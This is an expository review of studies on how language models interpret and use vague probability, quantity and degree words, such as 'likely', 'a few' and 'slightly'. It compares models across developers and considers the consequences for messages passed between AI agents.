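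A model with only a few different answers can't reach zero error, even if it is perfectly consistent. If it only answers 25, 50, 75 or 95, for example, its closest answer to 43 is 50, an error of 7 points. With k different answers, the lowest possible average error is 25/k, which Petridis and colleagues call the floor. They attribute any error above the floor to badly placed or inconsistent answers.

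Here are the results for 12 of the 19 models, including the best and the worst. The number before "B" in a model's name is how many billions of parameters (adjustable numbers) it has, a rough measure of its size.

| Model | Different answers (k) | Floor | Round-trip error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 15 | 1.67 | 4.49 |
| GPT-5.4 | 9 | 2.78 | 5.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 | 2.78 | 6.02 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15 | 1.67 | 6.63 |
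| Gemma 4 26B | 17 | 1.47 | 7.61 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 15 | 1.67 | 8.98 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14 | 1.79 | 15.02 |
| Gemma 4 8B | 20 | 1.25 | 20.69 |
| Qwen 14B | 8 | 3.12 | 26.31 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 10 | 2.50 | 26.77 |
| Mistral 7B | 8 | 3.12 | 27.01 |
| Llama 3 8B | 12 | 2.08 | 27.71 |

GPT-5.5 had the lowest error, but GPT-5.4 came closest to its own floor, at 2.24 points above it. A low floor can also result from erratic answering, which produces many different numbers. Gemma 4 8B gave 20 different answers, and when given the same number five times, it typically used about three different words for it, while GPT-5.4 chose the same word nearly every time.

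Four models did worse than if they had always answered 50, but their answers were not necessarily random. Petridis and colleagues checked this by shuffling each model's recovered numbers among its starting numbers 5,000 times. A model passed if its real pairing was better than almost every shuffled one, which meant its answers depended on the starting number. Qwen 14B and GPT-5.4 nano passed easily. They use the words in a partly orderly way, but their errors are so large that always answering 50 would still have been better.

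With 19 models to test, one or two could pass by luck, so the researchers also applied stricter thresholds. Llama 3 8B passed the more lenient correction but failed the stricter one. Only Mistral 7B failed under every correction, and about one shuffle in ten did as well as its real answers. The paper's discussion says that a "small subset" of models can't be distinguished from chance, but the results firmly support this only for Mistral 7B.

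A low round-trip error shows that a model uses probability words consistently, but the model could still mislead other readers. It could in principle write "likely" for 20 percent, read it back as 20 percent, and score perfectly. The test is most useful for ruling models out, because if a model can't recover its own number from its own word, there is little reason to expect another reader to do better. Several small models of the kind developers use to save money failed in this way.

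### Size or developer

Much of the difference between models in the round-trip test seems to come from their size. The cleanest comparison is within the GPT-5.4 series, because its three models share a version number. The full model had an error of 5.02, the mini version 8.98 and the nano version 26.77. Google's Gemma 4 26B also did far better than Gemma 4 8B. Anthropic's smallest model, Claude Haiku 4.5, had more than twice the error of the two larger Claude models, although Sonnet did slightly better than the larger Opus. The effect of size isn't proven, because models in one family can also differ in training, and each family supplied only two or three sizes.

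Among the large models, the developer made little difference. OpenAI's full-size GPT-5 models scored between 4.49 and 7.15, and the two larger Claude models fell inside that range. Meta, Mistral and Alibaba, the developer of Qwen, each had only one small model in the study, so we can't tell whether their poor results were due to the developer or the size. These scores measure how consistent each model's own answers are, and two very consistent models could still give the same word different numbers.

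Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, instead compared models by how often their answers were right when they used a given word. The models answered questions and expressed their confidence in words from a supplied list. The researchers then looked for the value of each word, from 0 to 1, that best predicted whether the answer was correct. For GPT-4o on a set of science questions, the value of "almost certain" was 0.68, compared with 0.92 in a table of human readings. "Very likely" was 0.36 compared with 0.85, and "likely" was 0 compared with 0.66.

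These values measure how accurate GPT-4o's own hedged answers were, so a low value for "likely" doesn't mean that it reads the word as "impossible". A model can interpret a word correctly and still use it in a wrong answer. There also seem to have been too few examples to tell some phrases apart, since "can", "reasonable to assume" and "very likely" all received exactly 0.355.

Duan and colleagues also used word values fitted to one model to predict another model's mistakes. They scored the predictions by the chance that a correct answer would get a higher confidence value than a wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. They found scores from 0.60 to 0.72 and conclude that models share much, but not all, of the structure of these words. However, the method is better at finding shared order than shared numbers, because halving all of a model's values would not change the score.

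The best comparison of the numbers given by different developers' models is *Large Language Models and Communication of Medical Probabilities* (Jackson, Andreadis and Ancker, 2025). In March 2025 the researchers asked four leading chatbots patients' questions about medical risk. The chatbots often avoided giving a number at first (in 31 percent of cases for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and more than 93 percent for ChatGPT-4o), so the researchers then instructed them to name one. They compared the answers with human averages from *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*, a 2021 review of 24 studies that is much newer than Mosteller and Youtz's pooled figures. The table gives average readings in percent for seven of the study's ten terms, in questions about mild conditions with no anxious wording.

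| Word | People | ChatGPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 | Grok 2.0 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| unlikely | 17.7 | 18.0 | 20.0 | 18.5 | 20.5 |
| possible | 43.3 | 24.7 | 55.5 | 13.8 | 26.2 |
| common | 58.7 | 38.5 | 65.5 | 24.5 | 16.5 |
| probable | 69.9 | 69.8 | 75.0 | 63.0 | 70.2 |
| likely | 71.9 | 67.5 | 74.2 | 66.8 | 67.8 |
| usual | 75.4 | 50.5 | 50.0 | 52.5 | 15.1 |
| very likely | 84.3 | 77.0 | 90.0 | 82.8 | 79.0 |

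The four chatbots gave "unlikely" and "likely" numbers close to people's and to one another's. None read "likely" as 80 percent, and three of the four put it slightly below the human average. The upward shift that Petridis and colleagues found therefore does not always appear. It may depend on the choice of models, the human benchmark, or whether the word appears alone or in a medical question.

The chatbots agreed less on "possible", where Gemini and Grok were almost 42 points apart. They also differed widely on "common" and "usual". Grok even read "possible" as a lower chance than "unlikely", and Claude read "usual" as lower than "unlikely" too. The low readings of "common" may partly come from European guidelines on side effects, which reserve the word for chances of 1 to 10 percent. A model that has learned both this use and the everyday one may give a number somewhere in between. That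 would not explain "usual", which the guidelines don't define.

These gaps are hard to explain by model size, because each chatbot was a mainstream product and none was obviously a small model. The results for "likely" and "unlikely" are consistent with the view that similar training text is enough for models to agree on what a word means, but the results for "possible" support the view that the meaning depends on which model receives it.

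Even the small gaps could change the outcome in the opening example, where the cut-off is 80 percent. If the four chatbots kept these average readings outside medicine, all four would postpone the backup if they read "likely". If they read "very likely", Gemini and Grok would run it, while ChatGPT and Claude would postpone it, though Claude's average is only one point below the cut-off.

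## Does context outweigh the word

Most of the readings compared so far came from questions on which the model had little basis for an estimate of its own, but a receiver often has one. The program that decides about the backup, for example, may have records showing that most earlier repairs overran, which would be a reason to doubt that this one is "likely" to finish in time. It then has to distinguish the sender's estimate from its own. Belem and colleagues tested whether models can do this.

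### Claims that a reader can check

The 94 people in the baseline study rated 14 expressions in claims that nobody could check, such as how many pets somebody's boss has. For the other half of the experiment, the researchers turned each of 30 easy trivia questions into a true statement and a false one, such as that the nearest planet to the sun is Mercury or that it is Mars. A separate group of 89 people read that a named speaker believed a statement was, say, "likely", and gave the probability from the speaker's perspective. The question is about the speaker's belief, not the facts, so a careful reader should give the same number for Mars as for Mercury.

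Between April and June 2024, the researchers put the same questions to ten models. They included two solved examples in the prompt, with "impossible" and "certain", and stressed that the answer should reflect the speaker's belief. A model that mixed in its own opinion was therefore making an error.

The test works only if the models can distinguish true statements from false ones. When Belem and colleagues asked four of them to label each statement true, false or unknown, GPT-4 labelled every uncheckable statement "unknown", every true statement "true" and 93 percent of the false statements "false". Gemini did worst on the false statements, labelling 83 percent correctly. A model that mistakes a false statement for a true one should read the speaker as more certain, so such mistakes would make the measured bias slightly too small.

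### Matching the typical person

The main score is proportional agreement, the share of human answers that match the reader's. For "almost certain", about 114 of the 188 human answers were the same number. GPT-4 also gave that number, so it scored 60.6 percent. People's answers for "possible" were so scattered that GPT-4 scored only 15.4 percent, and no other model scored higher. A reader that always gave the most common human answer would average 27.6 percent over all the expressions.

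| Reader | Uncheckable claims | Checkable claims | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average person | 17.6 | 16.7 | −0.9 |
| Gemini | 25.4 | 21.3 | −4.1 |
| GPT-4 | 24.4 | 22.1 | −2.3 |
| Llama 3 70B | 23.6 | 18.9 | −4.7 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 21.8 | 18.6 | −3.2 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 21.8 | 15.2 | −6.6 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 19.7 | 15.3 | −4.4 |
| GPT-4o | 18.9 | 15.2 | −3.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 17.8 | 10.1 | −7.7 |
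| OLMo 7B | 11.1 | 7.6 | −3.5 |
| Gemma 2B | 8.1 | 5.3 | −2.8 |

Seven of the ten models matched the typical human answer on the uncheckable claims significantly better than individual people did. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the score favours any reader that always gives the most common answer. Suppose 40 percent of people answer 70 for a word, 30 percent answer 60 and 30 percent answer 80. A reader that always answers 70 scores 0.40, while a person picked at random from this group scores 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.34 on average.

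The middle half of GPT-4's answers for an expression spanned only about 1 point on average, compared with 15 points for people. The word therefore determined GPT-4's reading almost completely in sentences about pets and flight times. This helps when agents message each other, because a receiver that reads "likely" the same way in every ordinary sentence is at least predictable.

### When the model knows the answer

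All ten models agreed less with people once the claims were checkable. Their scores fell by 4.3 points on average, compared with 0.9 for people. The human figure may be slightly too small, because Belem and colleagues excluded anyone whose answers barely followed the usual order of the words, which removed 5 people from the baseline group and 10 from the trivia group. If the trivia had badly confused some people, excluding them would have hidden the effect. But even if every excluded person had scored no better than random guessing, the human drop would be only about 1.4 points.

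The six best-scoring models gave readings 7.0 points lower on average when the statement was false than when it was true, a much larger gap than people showed. This prior-knowledge bias varied greatly by word. It was about 5.7 points for "uncertain" but 49.5 for "possible". For "possible", the truth of the statement therefore mattered nearly as much as changing "unlikely" to "likely", which would raise people's average reading by 54 points, from about 18 percent to about 72, in the medical averages given earlier. The bias also tended to be larger for positive words such as "likely" than for negative ones such as "unlikely".

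The difference may arise because "possible" gives so little information about the odds that the model relies on its own view, whereas "uncertain" suggests a probability near the middle of the scale. For most expressions, the word still influenced the reading more than the model's belief did.

Averaging over true and false statements together can hide the bias completely, because readings that are too high for true statements cancel out readings that are too low for false ones. GPT-4's mean absolute error, which compares such averages, was smaller on the checkable claims than on the uncheckable ones (3.8 points against 4.6), even though the model's agreement with people was lower on the checkable claims.

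To see whether the trivia questions were unusual, Belem and colleagues repeated the test with 400 statements from school science questions, half of them true. All the models except Gemma 2B again showed a significant gap, from 5.9 points for OLMo to 17.3 for Llama 3 70B. Gemma 2B's result doesn't count in its favour, because its ranking of the hedging words was poor to begin with. Llama 3 70B was among the best at matching people on uncheckable claims, so its gap shows that a model can read these words much as people do and still shift its reading towards what it believes.

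The size of the bias is less certain than its direction. Belem and colleagues say the gaps are smaller in the 400-statement set than in the trivia set, but gaps of 5.9 to 17.3 points don't look smaller than the trivia set's average of 7.0. They also say the bias is weaker at temperature 1, yet they report gaps there of 11.4 points for GPT-4o, 11.7 for GPT-4 and 27.9 for ChatGPT. The 7.0 figure probably either understates the trivia gap or was averaged differently.

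Models have a similar difficulty when there is no hedge. *Belief in the Machine* (2024) reports tests in which a speaker states a belief and the model has to confirm that the speaker holds it. GPT-4's accuracy was 93.4 percent when the belief was true and 22.0 percent when it was false. The paper suggests that training models to follow instructions may lead them to put factual accuracy ahead of acknowledging what somebody believes. If so, training a model hard to reject falsehoods could make it worse at reporting other people's views, and the bias would vary with each developer's training methods.

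### Same scale, different beliefs

The headline example shows what can happen when the receiver also writes the next message. The scientists used "probable" in both passages, but ChatGPT wrote a confident headline about climate change and one that mentioned only a "possible" link between vaccines and autism. When Belem and colleagues then asked for its own view, ChatGPT agreed with the climate claim and rejected the vaccine claim. Someone who sees only the vaccine headline reads "possible," which people take to mean about 43 percent in medical questions, when the scientists had written "probable," which means about 70 percent. One pair of headlines is weak evidence, though, and the trivia experiment is much stronger.

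It follows that two receivers can share a scale and still read the same message differently. Suppose both take "likely" to mean 80 percent in a neutral sentence, but each lets its own belief count for a fifth of the reading:

reading = 0.8 × value of the word + 0.2 × own belief

The weights are invented. One receiver's context shows the repair crew finishing early all month, so it starts from a 95 percent chance and reads the message as 83 percent. The other's context shows delays, so it starts from 30 percent and reads the message as 70 percent. With the cut-off at 80 percent, the first receiver runs the backup and the second postpones it. A shared glossary that fixed "likely" at 80 percent wouldn't have helped, because both receivers already used that value.

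The pessimistic receiver may be right to postpone, since it has evidence that the sender may lack. But it should count that evidence only once. If it gives equal weight to the sender's estimate of 80 percent and its own estimate of 30 percent, it should get 55 percent. Because it has already lowered the sender's estimate to 70, it gets 50 instead, which counts its evidence twice.

The error also grows along a chain. If three agents with the same 30 percent belief each pass on their reading as though it were the sender's, the original 80 percent becomes 70, then 62, then about 56. The final figure looks like the first sender's estimate, but nearly half its weight comes from the three agents' own belief.

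This example goes beyond the experiments because Belem and colleagues tested facts that models had learned in training, not beliefs formed from records or earlier messages. Nearly every model has learned that Mercury is the nearest planet to the sun, so different models would lean the same way on such facts. Their beliefs are more likely to differ on specialised subjects, or on recent events that one model's training data may cover and another's may not.

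### Chinese prompts

The language of a message is also part of its context. Tang and colleagues translated their 15 short sentences into Chinese and gave them to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which had also answered the English versions, and to Baidu's ERNIE-4. The table shows how many percentage points the median reading moved when the same model read Chinese instead of English.

| Phrase | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
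|---|---|---|
| highly likely | 10 | 10 |
| very good chance | 15 | 10 |
| we doubt | 65 | 40 |

These are some of the largest differences among the 17 phrases. The preprint describes the effect of language as minor in its introduction, but in its discussion it describes a "more significant divergence" when the prompts are in Chinese. Both descriptions are defensible because the effect depends so much on the phrase. A ten-point difference can move a reading across a cut-off, but "we doubt" is the only phrase whose meaning changes completely.

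Since "we doubt" normally means a low chance, a shift of 65 points is almost certainly upward. Translation may explain it. A common Chinese verb for "doubt", *huaiyi*, can also mean "suspect", and "we suspect that they will launch before us" suggests that they probably will. If the translated prompts used that verb, the models may have understood the Chinese sentence correctly. ERNIE-4's result fits this explanation, because its median for "we doubt" was 40 points away from that of the people in the English-language survey, by far its largest gap from them. An agent that translates a hedge before passing it on could therefore reverse its meaning without misjudging any probability.

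ERNIE-4 and the GPT models also differed when all received Chinese prompts, though the gaps were mostly smaller. For "almost certain", ERNIE-4's median was 11.5 points from GPT-3.5's and 7.5 from GPT-4's. For "we believe", the gaps were 10 and 5 points, and for "almost no chance" both were 4 points. The gaps on "almost certain" are the most surprising, because GPT-4's median matched people's exactly in English.

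ERNIE-4 differed significantly from people on 12 of the 17 phrases, the same number as GPT-4 in English. However, those people had rated English phrases. Belem and colleagues point out that phrases such as "probable" may mean something different in Chinese, and that this alone might explain why GPT-4's answers to Chinese prompts differ from an American benchmark. A survey of Chinese speakers would be needed to tell whether ERNIE-4 misreads Chinese hedges or reads them as its users do.

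### Sentences about "he" and "she"

Tang and colleagues also wrote ten sentences about a person's habits, such as waking at 6 a.m. or taking the bus to work, and gave every model except ERNIE-4 one version with "he" and one with "she". The choice of pronoun made almost no difference. Only GPT-4's answers for "probably" came close to differing significantly (p = 0.07), and the two medians were identical.

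The preprint nevertheless says that the models diverged more from people in gendered contexts and suggests that they have trouble with such contexts. The evidence for this is weak. GPT-3.5's median for "little chance" differed by 5 points between the "he" sentences and the neutral ones, and its median for "almost no chance" differed by 4. But the neutral sentences were about other subjects, such as film festivals, charity galas and crowded museums, which could explain the difference as easily as the pronoun. A fair test would use the same ten sentences with "they" in place of "he".

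The more useful result is that the sentence mattered little for some phrases. For "highly likely", "highly unlikely" and "improbable", some of the GPT results stayed at a single number whether the sentence was about baking cakes or reading before bed. People's answers varied much more. GPT-4's answers also had a narrow spread in the baseline test of Belem and colleagues. In both cases, the word largely determines how the model reads the sentence, as long as the model doesn't already treat the claim as clearly true or false.

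### Newer models, severity and base rates

All the models in these experiments date from 2023 and 2024, several generations ago. Searches found no replication on models from 2025 or 2026. Petridis and colleagues tested much newer models and cite the prior-knowledge bias, but they gave the models each word without a speaker or a claim. Their finding that large models use these words consistently therefore can't show whether the bias has shrunk. Llama 3 70B showed the bias despite its human-like scale, which is a reason not to assume that it has.

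Searches also found no study that varied base rate and severity separately to see how each affects a model's reading. Both can shift people's readings, and models may have learned the same habits from human writing. The prior-knowledge bias doesn't settle the question, because a base rate can be a legitimate clue to what a speaker means. A forecaster who calls snow "probable" knows what month it is, so a reader can reasonably infer a higher figure in December than in October. By contrast, someone who thinks Mars is probably the nearest planet to the sun evidently doesn't know the answer, so the reader's own knowledge is no guide to how sure that person is.

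The severity of an outcome affects how people write hedges as well as how they read them, which raises a further problem between agents. According to Ulmer and colleagues, people also hedge more when they address somebody of higher status. The same researchers analysed text from five commercial models and found that the models' use of uncertainty expressions also depended heavily on the subject and the conversation. A receiver that allows for softened bad news, as a person would, will overestimate the risk if the sending model doesn't soften it. A test would need to use the same known probability for a mild and a severe outcome, and compare the words the sender chooses with the numbers the receiver infers from them.

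## How models read words for amounts

The sender of the maintenance message also wrote that "a few tables" needed a change. A receiver can put "likely" somewhere between 0 and 1 without any information about the repair, but to put a number on "a few" it needs to have what is being counted and the total. People find this hard too. Respondents in Wark's survey largely agreed on what "likely" meant but not on "few" or "many".

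### What the number depends on

As *From Word Models to World Models* (2023) points out, people take "many mugs" on a table to mean a very different number from "many grains of sand". Expectations can explain the difference. In *How many manys?*, a study of how people use the word, "many" has a fixed threshold, but the threshold applies to what people expect in the situation. In a simple version of this idea, a number n counts as many if

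P(X < n) ≥ θ,

where X is the number the reader would expect to find in such a situation and θ is the threshold.

If θ is 0.95, a reader who thinks that 95 percent of office tables hold fewer than five mugs will call five mugs "many". If the same reader thinks that 95 percent of beach house tables have fewer than 2,000 grains of sand, "many grains" starts at 2,000. A reader who pictures a café table may expect up to 20 mugs, so "many mugs" starts much higher for that reader, even with the same θ. These figures are invented, but they show how two readers could share a definition of "many" and still disagree about the amount. *How many manys?* concludes that a single threshold can account for how people use the word, although more flexible versions may fit the data slightly better.

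The meaning of a word like "many" also depends on the size of the set. "Many tests failed" could refer to the number of failures or to their share of the total, and 40 failures are most of a set of 50 tests but less than 1% of a set of 5,000. Psychologists have found that the number people understand by "several marbles" depends on how many marbles there are to choose from.

Moxey and Sanford, psychologists who studied quantity words in the 1990s, found that "few" and "a few" also direct attention to opposite groups. "A few people were at the party" is about the people who came, while "few people were at the party" is about those who stayed away. They also found that a speaker's choice of quantity word can reveal how many the speaker had expected. The difference in attention could matter in a handoff even if both phrases stand for the same number. An agent that reads "a few servers responded"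 may go ahead and use those servers, whereas one that reads "few servers responded" may take it as a reason to find out what happened to the rest.

### Describing pictures

Most of the recent research uses pictures, because the number of objects in a picture is known. For *VAQUUM*, Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2025) collected 20,300 ratings from 203 people on 1,089 photographs, each showing 2 to 100 objects of one kind. Participants saw a sentence such as "There are a few apples in the image" and moved a slider to rate its accuracy. The sentences used "few", "a few", "some", "many" or "a lot of", or had no quantity word.

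The number of objects affected people's ratings more than twice as strongly as the objects' usual size or the share of the picture they filled. As the number rose, ratings rose for "many" and "a lot of", fell for "few" and "a few", and fell less steeply for "some". A statistical model based on the word, these three features, and differences between participants and kinds of object explained about half of the variation in ratings. The curves for "few" and "a few" were similar. This fits Moxey and Sanford's account, because a question about accuracy wouldn't pick up a difference in emphasis.

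Wong and colleagues then tested five vision-language models, which take pictures as well as text. They asked, "How would you describe the amount of apples in the image?" and measured the probability each model gave to each sentence as an answer. In a later test, they asked the models to choose the most accurate sentence from a list. The table shows how the models' results correlated with people's ratings, where 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is no relation and a negative figure means the model tended to favour sentences that people rated lower.

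| Model | "a few", as an answer | "a few", from a list | "a lot of", as an answer | "a lot of", from a list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 0.39 | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.33 |
| Molmo | 0.20 | 0.31 | −0.21 | 0.35 |
| InstructBLIP | 0.04 | 0.00 | −0.04 | 0.04 |
| BLIP-2 | −0.19 | not tested | 0.13 | not tested |

Even the best models matched people only moderately. In LLaVA-OneVision, a higher count made "many" and "a lot of" more probable. A higher count made "a few" less probable, but the sentence without a quantity word became less probable at almost the same rate, so the model may have learned little about "a few" in particular.

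Wong and colleagues don't report how well the models agreed with one another. But on "a lot of" in the first test, LLaVA-OneVision's and Molmo's answers correlate with the same ratings at 0.54 and −0.21, so they can't correlate with each other at more than about 0.71. The two models must therefore have differed somewhat, and may have differed much more. They are built on similar language models, while LLaVA-NeXT uses a different one and its result is much closer to LLaVA-OneVision's. With so few models, the evidence is weak, but it suggests that models built on similar language models don't necessarily use quantity words the same way.

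Molmo was also inconsistent on "a lot of": its responses disagreed with people's on the open question but agreed with them when it chose from a list. When the researchers asked for a score from 0 to 100 instead, the three models that gave usable answers mostly chose scores near one end or the other. The two LLaVA models accepted "some" for almost any number of objects, perhaps because they took it to mean "at least one". An agent could therefore use a quantity word by one standard when writing and interpret it by another when reading. All five models date from 2023 or 2024 and are small, so larger ones may be more consistent.

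### The same words from four developers

*Quantification and object perception in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Montero, Moskvina and colleagues, 2025) is the closest comparison of models from different developers. The researchers showed 240 people, 40 in each of six languages, pictures of 100 black squares and white circles. Participants chose "a few", "some", "many" or "most" to describe the squares, and separately estimated what percentage of the shapes were squares. The estimates make it possible to distinguish models that miscount from models that use the words differently. Five models answered the same questions: OpenAI's GPT-4o and o4-mini, Google's Gemma 3, Z.ai's GLM-4.6V and the Allen Institute for AI's Molmo 2.

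When people used "most", their most common estimate was that 91 to 100 percent of the shapes were squares. The models' most common estimate was 51 to 70 percent. Three of the models tended to underestimate the number of squares when there were more than 50, which may explain part of the gap. But o4-mini and GLM-4.6V, which are trained to reason at length before answering, estimated fairly accurately and still differed from people. Half of people's uses of "many" fell between 40 and 80 percent, while half of these two models' uses fell between 30 and 50 percent. They seem to switch to "most" at around half, while people often keep saying "many" well beyond that. If one of these models writes that "most files are intact" and means 60 percent, a reader may think nearly all the files are.

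The models also differed from one another. o4-mini ranked the four words as people did, but GLM-4.6V rarely used "many" and said "some" instead. GPT-4o used "most" for almost every percentage, including many that it had itself estimated to be below half. If it estimated that 45 percent of servers had updated and reported that "most servers have updated", a receiver that takes the word literally could conclude that a majority had. GLM-4.6V's word choices also varied by language in a way that people's didn't. It relied mainly on the words for "a few" and "most" in Greek and on those for "some" and "most" in Catalan.

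These results are clearer evidence than those for "likely" that each model has its own pattern. But Montero and colleagues grouped the models by type in their significance tests, so the differences between individual developers' models were described but not tested for significance. The models were also choosing words for pictures, whereas an agent that receives a message has only the sentence and what it already knows.

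### Totals stated in the text

*Are LLMs Models of Distributional Semantics?* (2024) reports an older experiment that used only text. Each question gave a total number of objects and how many were yellow, such as 234 of 500 balls, and asked, for example, whether many were yellow. The totals ranged from 10 to 1,000, and some versions replaced the balls with bicycles, cups or other objects. The researchers recruited 400 people and tested 15 models, then looked for the share of yellow objects at which "yes" became a more common answer than "no".

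For people, "many" started at about 44 percent of the total and "few" stopped at about 40 percent. Neither percentage changed significantly with the size of the total, so people who know the total apparently read both words as shares of it.

For 11 of the 15 models, the share needed for "many" fell significantly as the total rose. The decline for GPT-4 was about three times as steep as the decline for people, which was small and statistically uncertain. The 11 models may have responded partly to the number of balls as well as the share. If 50 balls always count as "many", the share needed is half when the total is 100 but only a tenth when it is 500. The size of the effect varied widely between models, and for one version of Qwen the share rose slightly, though not significantly. Two models may therefore read "many" differently even when a message states the total.

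The paper's main conclusion is that models match people better on exact phrases such as "more than half" than on vague words. Its table of group averages supports this only for the three GPT models, whose gap from people was 6.7 percentage points on "more than half" and 15.7 on "many". The open models trained to follow instructions showed the reverse, with gaps of 30.9 points on "more than half" and 16.1 on "many". On "few", the GPT models had the largest average gap of any group, at 27.7 points, although the paper describes them as consistently closest to people.

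Researchers have disagreed about whether larger models understand "few" less well. In 2022, Michaelov and Bergen tested models on sentences such as "Few postmen carry…", which could end with "mail" or "oil". They reasoned that a model that understands "few" should assign "oil" a higher probability than "mail", and larger models did so less often. Gupta (2023), in *Probing Quantifier Comprehension in Large Language Models*, reanalysed their data without the quantity word and got almost the same results, so the test had mainly measured how well models predict typical endings, such as "mail" after "postmen carry".

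Gupta instead compared the probability of the same ending after different words, such as whether "mail" became less probable when "few" replaced "most". Larger models did better, but the best, a version of GPT-3, passed only about 61 percent of the time, when guessing would give 50. He also compared "most postmen carry mail" with "postmen carry mail" and reported that larger models got worse at "most". That result is hard to interpret because "postmen carry mail" is already a generalisation, so adding "most" barely changes what should come next.

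In *From Word Models to World Models*, a language model turned English descriptions of objects into program code. Without being given a definition, it translated "only a few" as at most three objects. That limit suits mugs on a table but would be far too low for sand or for a database with thousands of tables. It also allows zero objects, which "only a few" normally rules out. At a higher temperature, the model translated "most" in several different ways, so a single answer at a low temperature would have hidden some of the variation.

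### "Often", "rare" and the missing comparison

We found no study that compares how current text models read "a few", "several" or "often". Differences between developers' models are therefore much less well measured for these words than for probability words. Petridis and colleagues, for example, tested no words for amounts or frequencies.

"Often" and "rarely" describe how frequently events happen, and early models hardly used them. In *oLMpics* (2019), people added "never", "rarely", "sometimes", "often" or "always" to statements such as "Chickens have horns". "Rarely" or "often" was the correct answer in 19 percent of the training examples, but models chose one of the two less than 1 percent of the time. In an informal demonstration in *Mind Readings*, Penn (2025), a marketing consultant, asked several recent chatbots to put numbers on words from "never" to "always". Grok 3 and Claude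 3.5 Sonnet both answered 50 for "sometimes", but two matching answers are very little evidence of how well the models agree in general.

Jackson and colleagues asked four chatbots medical questions. The results are better evidence, because "common" and "usual" describe how often something happens and the chatbots differed widely on both. Official definitions may make such words harder to read consistently. A "rare" side effect on a European drug label affects at most 1 person in 1,000, and a "very rare" one at most 1 in 10,000, according to VUMC News' *AI gets risk wrong in the clinic* (2026). In the United States, a disease is rare if fewer than 200,000 Americans have it at any one time, or fewer than about 1 in 1,650. A "rare" software error might affect 1 request in 50, so an agent that applied the drug-label meaning to an error report would underestimate the error rate at least twentyfold.

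## How models act on words for degree and urgency

The maintenance message also asked for "a slight change" and ended with "High priority". The receiver can check "likely" by waiting to see whether the repair finishes in time, and "a few" by counting the affected tables, but no measurement would show how large a "slight" change is or how urgent "high priority" is. The receiver interprets these words by choosing how large a change to make and which other work can wait.

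### Ten words, five values

Tabach (2026), in *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?*, measured how Claude Haiku 4.5 acts on degree words. This small Anthropic model made larger round-trip errors than the bigger Claude models. In a simulated workplace, it divided working time among three tasks, with shares that had to total 100 percent. It could change the shares only by calling a software tool that accepts exact numbers. Tabach asked it to increase the time for one task, innovation, and varied only the degree word and the starting point.

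One version of the instruction was "Architects should spend slightly more time on innovation", or the same sentence with one of nine other words in place of "slightly". It didn't mention how much time they already spent on it. The other version stated the current share, which took ten values from 0 to 89 percent. Tabach ran every request 30 times at temperature 0 and 30 times at 0.7. Another 20 checks used exact numbers, bringing the total to 6,620 runs. That total overstates the amount of evidence, because there were only 110 different requests, and at temperature 0 most repeats gave the same answer.

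These are the results at temperature 0:

| Words | Median share, no starting point given | Runs with no action, starting from 89% |
|---|---|---|
| slightly, marginally, somewhat, mildly | 50% | 0 of 120 |
| moderately | 45% | 0 of 30 |
| considerably, substantially, significantly | 60–70% | 90 of 90 |
| dramatically | 70% | 29 of 30 |
| drastically | 70% | 2 of 30 |

Without a starting point, the ten words produced only five different medians. The four weakest words gave exactly 50 percent every time, while "moderately" gave less than "slightly". Tabach suggests that the model may have taken "moderately" as advice to keep things moderate. Otherwise the model mostly followed the expected order, with a rank correlation of 0.845, where 1 would be perfect. But Tabach came up with the expected order himself and hasn't yet tested it on people.

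The instruction left out how much time the architects were already spending, so it is hard to say whether 50 percent is a sensible answer to "slightly more". Tabach thinks the model may choose the midpoint when it is unsure how large a change to make. But he didn't test an instruction without a degree word, so 50 percent could be the model's usual response to any request for an increase.

### The same word from another starting point

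When the instruction stated the current share, that share seemed to matter far more than the word. Tabach calculated that grouping the results by current share could explain 0.782 of the variation in their ranking, while grouping them by word could explain 0.079. He argues that the word would have dominated if it had a numeric meaning for the model.

That doesn't follow, because his main measure is the final share, not the increase. A model that always adds 2 points for "slightly" and 20 for "drastically" would raise a share of 10 percent to 12 or 30, and a share of 50 percent to 52 or 70. Changing the starting point would then move the result by 40 points, and changing the word would move it by only 18, even though each word has a fixed meaning.

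The size of the increases is better evidence. When innovation's share started at 0 or 5 percent, the stronger words led to a median share about 40 points higher than the weaker ones did. From 50 percent, the gap was 5 points. From 75 percent, all ten words led to 80 percent. The share could still have risen by 25 points, so the 100 percent limit doesn't fully explain why "slightly" and "drastically" had the same effect.

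The balance also reversed at low starting points, where the word mattered more. For starting points up to 25 percent, the word explained 65.3 percent of the variation and the starting point 12.5 percent. For those between 32 and 75 percent, the word explained 6.5 percent and the starting point 88.0 percent. Tabach chose where to divide the range after seeing the results, and these shares again exaggerate the effect of the starting point, especially across the wider upper range.

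People would probably adjust for the starting point too. A 1959 survey by Cliff found that words such as "slightly" and "extremely" act as fairly stable multipliers of the adjective that follows, but it didn't involve changing a setting. Without a human comparison, we can't tell whether Haiku reads degree words differently from people. The experiment supports the prediction that the situation often affects the action more than the word does. If the sender believes a setting is at 5 percent but the receiver sees it at 75 percent, "increase it drastically" may produce a far smaller change than the sender expects, even if both agents run on the same model.

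### Acting or doing nothing

When the share started at 89 percent, the model took no action in 121 of 300 runs. It acknowledged the request in writing but didn't call the tool, usually because the shares had to total 100 percent. Requests with "slightly" always produced a small increase, while those with "significantly" never produced any.

When the model didn't know the starting point, it answered 70 percent for both "dramatically" and "drastically". When the starting point was 89 percent, it almost always refused to act on "dramatically" but almost always acted on "drastically", so a sender can't assume the two words are interchangeable. Tabach explains that "drastically" works like "as much as possible", which a receiver can always satisfy, and he describes the model as pushing to the "ceiling". But the model's median answer for "drastically" was 91.2 percent, only 2.2 points above the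 start, which is far from the ceiling unless the simulation had some other limit.

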